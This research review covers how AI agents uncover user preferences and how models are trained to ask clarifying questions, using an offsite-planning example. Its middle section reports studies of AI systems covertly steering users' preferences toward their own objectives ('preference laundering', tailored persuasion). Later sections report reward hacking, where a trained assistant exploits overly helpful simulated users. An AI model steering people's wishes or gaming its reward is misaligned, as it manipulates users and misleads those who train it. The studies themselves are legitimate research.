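Some preferences appear only after the agent has begun to search or book. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on four kinds of preference in online shopping and travel. Some are firm but unstated, and others are flexible. Some are impossible to meet, so the agent has to explain the problem and find out what the user would accept instead. The fourth kind, "triggered" preferences, are those that form only when the agent mentions something the user hadn't considered. For example, a runner may learn from the agent that some shoes have carbon-fibre plates, and then decide that she wants a pair with plates.

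The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference at most 29% of the time in shopping and 21% in travel, across 100 scenarios in each setting. In shopping, the five models scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on firm unstated preferences, but between 0.09 and 0.30 on triggered ones. The triggered scores are rough because the shopping scenarios contained only about 35 triggered preferences. In travel, agents did about as badly on impossible preferences as on triggered ones.

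Telling the agents to consider their uncertainty before each step didn't reliably help. On travel tasks, it reduced Llama 3.1 70B's completion rate from 96% to 23%, because the model kept asking questions until it ran out of turns. General questions could not uncover a triggered preference, because the simulated user revealed it only when the agent mentioned the relevant feature.

For the offsite, the agent should therefore mention unusual facts about a venue even if the manager hasn't asked. If it tells her that the farmhouse has no mobile signal, she may rule the house out or realise that she wants a day without phones.

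### Three drafts for the offsite

The brief still lists the purpose of the trip as undecided. The agent has a free hold on the farmhouse, so it writes three drafts with the same house, dates and cost, which differ only in how the team spends its time:

- Six working sessions, ending with a written plan for the year.
- Planning in the mornings and free afternoons.
- No sessions, with a long lunch, a walk on a step-free path and an early drive home.

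The manager expects to like the second draft. As she reads the first, she imagines presenting it to the team and thinks of two colleagues who have worked every weekend since January. She starts crossing out sessions, then does the same in the second draft. The agent adds that the company doesn't need her plan for the year until June, which she hadn't thought to ask about. She decides that the team needs rest and asks for an hour to talk about what made the winter so hard, which was in none of the drafts.

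When asked directly, she had said only "planning, I suppose, or maybe everyone just needs a break". The drafts gave her real trade-offs to react to, much like the choices that settled people's preferences fastest in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment. Because the drafts all used the same venue, the agent could tell that she was reacting to the schedule and not to the house.

### Telling help from steering

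A sceptic could say that the agent wrote an appealing draft about rest and the manager adopted it. Slovic reports a similar worry about doctors, raised by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. If patients form their preferences during a consultation, the doctor is helping to construct those preferences and has to do so without dominating the patient. MacLean offered no simple rules for this.

A good intake collects the kind of information about a person that an agent can use to influence their decisions. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three shares that were about equally good investments, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. When it fitted its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it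 did not. The recommendation and the evidence were the same in both cases.

People in the experiment noticed the influence but changed their rankings anyway. They didn't rate the tailored AI as more trustworthy, more likeable or more often correct, so a company that monitored only its users' ratings would have missed the effect. But the AI in the experiment argued for one side, which is a stronger push than three drafts with no recommendation.

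One way to tell help from steering is to ask whose goal the influence serves. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, and *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) looks at whether the influence mainly serves the system or its designer. If the agent's maker earned a commission on catered retreats and the manager didn't know, the rest draft would be suspect. An auditor can check this without reading the conversation, by looking at how the company makes money and what it rewards in training.

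But an agent can steer people without anyone having planned it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that gradually shifts a user's wishes towards its own objectives while appearing to serve those wishes. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences by changing what they want, so satisfying those preferences doesn't rule out steering. CoShop and DiscoverLLM can't detect the problem either, because their simulated users have hidden targets that no agent can alter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over people who start with no direction.

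The agent can guard against crude steering by writing its drafts in equal detail, showing them in random order and recommending none of them. But it still chose to contrast work with rest, and it left out the option of cancelling the trip and giving everyone two days off. A company could test for steering by varying the order and wording of the options across many managers and checking whether their choices change as well. It can't run this test on one manager, who decides only once.

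**Giving reasons** helps if it lets the person object. The agent might write, "I included a draft about rest because you said everyone might need a break." However, the AI in the share-ranking experiment influenced people even though they knew it was doing so. The manager's own reasons are also weak evidence that the preference is hers. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) gave people false feedback about their earlier answers on political issues. Many of those who accepted the feedback then justified views they had never expressed, and their attitudes shifted to match. In a related experiment, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, the changes were still there a week later and were largest in people who could explain themselves freely.

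**Later endorsement** means that the person still approves afterward. Kanwal and Tran include it among their proposed limits on how an AI system may influence people, and it would catch choices that someone soon regrets. But the person looks back with the preferences that the conversation gave her, so an AI that steers her effectively enough will pass this test. The manager will also never know how the planning trip she didn't take would have gone, and two days of rain could make her regret a good decision.

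Kanwal and Tran also want limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences. A tight limit could rule out the manager's move from planning to rest, which may be the most useful thing the agent did for her. They discuss a stricter rule from earlier work, which allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing, whichever preferences the person ends up with. Doing nothing always passes, so an agent that followed this rule would often do nothing.

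The agent can get better evidence from outside the conversation. Before the agent wrote any drafts, the manager had mentioned that everyone might need a break, so the idea didn't come from the agent. Whether the team is exhausted is partly a question of fact, so the agent can suggest that she ask them before it pays the deposit. If most of them would rather plan the year, the farmhouse suits that too.

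## Can models be trained to ask better questions?

Designers can improve an agent's questions with better instructions, a formula or a second agent. They can also train the underlying model to ask questions. This training has to overcome the habit of answering with a confident guess, which ordinary training seems to encourage.

### Why ordinary training favours a guess

Companies commonly train chat models on comparisons. A rater reads a conversation and picks the better of two possible next replies, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the one picked. Suppose a manager writes, "Book an offsite for my team in March". One reply gives a full plan for an offsite at a conference hotel, and the other asks what the trip is for. The rater doesn't see how the conversation would have continued after the question, so the plan looks more helpful even if the manager would hate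 it.

Automatic tests can also reward guessing over asking. If a test checks for a finished booking and the hotel the agent guesses suits half of all managers, guessing scores 0.5 on average, while asking scores 0 because the agent hasn't booked anything yet. If the test ran for one more turn, and the agent booked correctly 90% of the time after hearing the answer, asking would score 0.9 on average.

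*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares two replies to a request for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply guessed wrongly what the user wanted, and the other asked. A model rated the guess as more helpful, and both replies scored zero on a test of the code. The question scored clearly higher only when the score included the next few turns of the conversation.

The most direct evidence about training data comes from Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They examined UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons between replies used to train models, and found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. They also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on these comparisons and tested ten versions saved during training by having each continue real emotional support conversations. The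 longer a version had been trained, the less it agreed with the human supporters about when to ask for clarification (a correlation of −0.78).

UltraFeedback's preferences are synthetic, but agreement also fell by about 40% in models that other researchers had trained on human preferences. The estimates are rough because clarifying questions were rare, making up about 3% of the human supporters' messages and under 1% of the model's.

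In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) only "speculate" that rating each reply on its own causes the problem, but their experiment supports the idea. They trained models on factual questions, some of them ambiguous, and varied how they decided which reply to label as better. The models' answers improved by 4% to 5% when the labels took account of the answer given after the user's clarification, compared with labels based on the next reply alone.

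Together, these studies are good evidence that ordinary training can discourage questions in small models from 2023 and 2024. They are weaker evidence about current products, because none examined the companies' own training data. However, *Let Me Clarify* (2026), from October, still describes clarifying behaviour as rare in practice.

### Three early remedies

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) rewarded questions that made an ideal answer more likely. GPT-4 read a profile of an invented user and wrote an ideal answer to that user's request. A smaller model, which could not see the profile, asked a simulated user up to three questions. The researchers ran ten conversations for each request and profile, and kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable. They trained the smaller model on the conversations they kept, then repeated the process. After two rounds, its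 answers beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks.

Training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering and risked teaching it only to ask, so Andukuri and colleagues ended each training conversation with an answer from the previous version of the model. Newer methods keep the basic signal but also learn from conversations that went badly. For example, the clarifier that Deng and colleagues trained for shop and airline tasks loses reward when a question makes the customer's true goal harder to predict.

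CollabLLM credits a reply for the conversation that follows it. After each candidate reply, a simulated user and the model continue for a few turns, and a program scores the result:

reward = success at the task − penalty for length + rating of how engaging the conversation was

The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, did on average 18.5% better than the same model when it was only instructed to ask questions. That gain is relative, and the scores were low. In maths, for instance, correct answers rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

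Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. People with the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those with the ordinary model and 15.6% less than those with the instructed one, which often asked needless questions. They were also more satisfied, though some complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. DiscoverLLM, described in the last section, extends this approach to users who haven't formed a preference yet.

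In *Tell Me More!*, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) added a separate model that questions the user before the agent acts. They built IN3, a set of over 1,300 tasks such as "Locate the best yoga class in my city", with notes on what each one leaves out. One copy of GPT-4 played the user, and another, which could read the notes, asked the questions. A small model called Mistral-Interact was trained to imitate the questioner and pass a clearer request to the agent, but the training didn't reward it for how the task turned out.

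Mistral-Interact correctly judged whether a task was vague more than 85% of the time. But 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague, so a model that labeled every task vague would have scored 88%. Mistral-Interact also recovered over 70% of the most important missing details, which is better evidence that it had learned something.

Later systems keep the separate questioner but train it on results. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rewarded a small model for asking relevant, answerable questions about software faults. A user can say which web address appears in an error message, but probably not which internal error-handling logic failed. With this model's questions, a coding agent fixed 36.8% of the faults, which was 88% of its success rate with complete reports. It fixed the same share with GPT-5's questions, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per fault, compared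 with the small model's 3.0.

### IntentRL and research reports

An agent that spends half an hour searching the web before it writes a report can waste that time if it misunderstands the request. For example, someone who asks for a report on AI research agents may be a product manager who cares only about commercial products. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to question the user first and produce a fuller request.

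They started with 50 detailed requests from a benchmark that also supplies criteria for grading the reports. A language model cut each request down to a vague one and listed what it had removed, along with preferences that were implied by the criteria but missing from the original request. Another model turned these hidden details into questions and arranged them in a graph, where some questions come up only after a particular answer. For the offsite, a question about sharing rooms would come up only if the manager wanted to stay overnight. Different routes through the graphs gave 371 practice conversations.

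In training, the model reads part of a conversation and writes the next question, which earns:

reward = 2 × similarity to the closest detail worth asking about now + format score

The similarity score measures how close the two texts are in meaning and is at most 1. The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two and 0 for three or more. If the question repeats an earlier one, is off topic or only restates the request, a penalty replaces the similarity score. The penalty is −3 for one repeated question and −11 for the third repeat in a conversation.

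A model trained only on the practice conversations drifted off the subject and kept repeating questions when a real exchange departed from them. Luo and colleagues therefore had it question a simulated user, added those conversations to the practice ones and trained a fresh copy on both. The simulated user objects to repetitive or irrelevant questions and answers the others from its list of hidden details.

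On 50 new requests, with up to nine questions each, 36% of the trained model's questions matched a hidden detail, and together they uncovered 27% of the details. The paper's definitions swap these two measures, but its results for shorter conversations make sense only if the measures are read as they are here. The corresponding figures were 18% and 13% for CollabLLM, 11% and 7% for the clarifying step in OpenAI's research product, and 5% and 6% for the method of Qian and colleagues.

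Four commercial research agents then wrote reports from the clarified requests. The table shows the overall grades.

| Research agent | No questions | Agent's own questions | Best other method | IntentRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 40.7 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | not tested | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 40.3 | 41.5 | 44.9 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | not tested | 41.1 | 42.1 |

These gains probably overstate how well IntentRL works. Some of the hidden details came from the grading criteria, so the research agent could learn what the graders would look for from the answer to a good question. Every method could benefit from this, but only IntentRL had been trained on details of that kind. On a second benchmark, CollabLLM did slightly better than IntentRL with two of the four agents. When users began with the original, detailed requests, IntentRL's questions raised the grade only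 from 45.2 to 46.8. All the users who answered questions were simulated.

Without the penalties, the model scored just as well on prepared conversations, but with the simulated user, the share of its questions that matched a hidden detail fell from 36% to 13%. Asking more questions did not always improve the reports, which were worse after twelve questions than after nine.

### Learning to ask when people may stop answering

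The strongest test with real people comes from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026), in which Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues trained a model to find out what picture someone wants. They had a language model split long descriptions of photographs into separate details. For each description, they hid between 1 and 15 details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. One request mentioned a yellow caution sign but not the black horse and buggy on it.

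The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who had the full description but was told to answer only what was asked. It then wrote its own description of the picture, and a judge checked this for the hidden details:

reward = hidden details recovered ÷ details hidden

The assistant held 32 conversations about each request, and training favoured the ones that scored above their average. A detail that is easy to guess, such as a blue sky, tends to raise all 32 scores, so training gives little credit for guessing it. The number of questions equalled the number of hidden details, so the assistant had to learn which questions to ask but not how many.

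On 78 new pictures, the model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the gain came from the conversation and not from better guessing.

Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience at any point, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. But with impatient users, this version recovered only 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users. When they could choose how many questions to ask, both versions stopped too early, and their recovery fell by 7 to 13 points.

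In the test with real people, 76 participants each tried to reproduce six photographs, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. With the photograph in view throughout, they wrote a request and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The researchers had registered their plan in advance. The table shows averages per picture. Its last two rows show how much closer the result came to the original after the questions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

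| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, picture | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People therefore got about twice the improvement with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that skill learned with simulated users can carry over to real ones. But the improvement in the pictures is small in absolute terms, and the study doesn't show whether people liked them better. It also compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so a stronger model with good instructions might have done as well.

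The lower number of questions is harder to interpret. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they felt they had said enough. Some may instead have tired of the questions, which were about 21 words longer than the untrained model's. The task was also easier than planning an offsite in one respect, because participants could look at exactly what they wanted and the manager can't.

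### Simulated users who answer too well

All the methods above train on users who know the answer and usually give it. In Li and colleagues' method, whose reward uses a frozen copy of the model, GPT-4o plays the user, knows the true intent and stays fixed during training. IntentRL's simulated user tells the model when a question is irrelevant, which a real manager may be too polite to do. In Ask2Decide, people withheld the fact needed to correct a wrong plan far more often than an ordinary simulated user did.

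A model can learn to depend on this help. Pranav M R and colleagues checked 667 of the simulated user's answers to their trained assistant. Only 1% of the details in them were volunteered, so the assistant got most of what it learned by asking. But 31% of the answers contained two or more hidden details, although the simulated user was supposed to give one at a time. The assistant had a fixed number of questions, so it gained by asking for more in each one, which may explain why its questions grew longer.

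*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a similar problem with a counselling model. At step 37 of its training, a new penalty was added for replies that overwhelmed the person with several questions at once.

### Needless questions

A reward for useful questions can also teach a model to ask when nothing is missing. After CollabLLM was trained on coding, Wu and colleagues tested it on questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask when something is unclear, the training helps only when at least a third of questions are ambiguous, so a manager who usually writes clear requests would be better off with the untrained model.

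Zhang and colleagues guard against this by preferring the direct answer whenever a question would do no better. A penalty can also work, as in IntentRL, but it has to be the right size. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found a similar problem in models that learn to decline questions they cannot answer. Their accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply when there was no penalty for declining needlessly.

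Too large a penalty brings back the guessing. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) deals with this in its scoring by making irrelevant questions cheap at first and more expensive as the conversation goes on:

penalty = 1 ÷ κ^(number of relevant preferences still unknown)

Here κ is roughly the number of ways to read each ambiguity, usually 2 or 3. If κ is 2 and three preferences are unknown, the agent loses an eighth of a point for asking an irrelevant question. Once it knows everything it needs, it loses a full point for the same question.

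### Skill that may not transfer

CollabLLM shows that a model trained to ask questions in coding tasks can also ask them in another subject, but its judgement about when to ask does not transfer. The method of Qian and colleagues did well on its own tasks, yet it barely improved research reports and sometimes made them slightly worse. IntentRL kept some of its advantage on new benchmarks, but these also involved research reports. The shopping model that Dai and colleagues trained still failed on most vague requests for products.

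What makes a question good depends partly on the subject. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that, of the kinds of missing information, error messages were most closely tied to success in fixing software, though the ranking was uncertain. Knowing this wouldn't help an agent choose a farmhouse for someone. Habits such as not repeating a question, or not asking for something the person can't know, should transfer more easily, but these studies did not test them separately.

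### When training is worth the trouble

The simplest alternative to training is to tell a model to ask questions. When Shaikh and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 in 2023, it asked too often, with follow-up questions in 42% of its replies, compared with 28% of the human supporters' messages. The timing of its questions hardly improved. Newer models can respond much better to such an instruction, as Codex did on HiL-Bench.

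A model may not need special training to ask efficiently. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores models on both success and the burden of their questions. On one measure of lost value, GPT-4.1 ranked second, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. K2-Think V2 often found the right intent but asked so many questions that its overall score was strongly negative. Instructions made some models more efficient and helped others find the intent more often.

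Explicit calculation is another alternative to training, and it sometimes works better. REVOIR and CAPE both outperformed models trained for the same task. The evidence favours a small statistical model like CAPE when a company has many users' answers about the same set of preferences. When the agent can list the likely intents and has time to compare questions, it can calculate which one to ask.

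Training looks most worthwhile for tasks that come up thousands of times, have results a program can check, and go wrong in ways the company can reproduce. Software faults and image requests meet these conditions better than research reports, whose grades depend on a judge. In these cases, a small trained model can match a larger one while asking fewer questions, or at least do considerably better than it did before training.

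None of this suits an offsite, because each one is different, few people book them often, and only the manager can say whether it went well. A company that builds an agent for her should start with a strong current model and well-tested instructions. If it later trains the model on real conversations, it should include plenty of requests that need no question.
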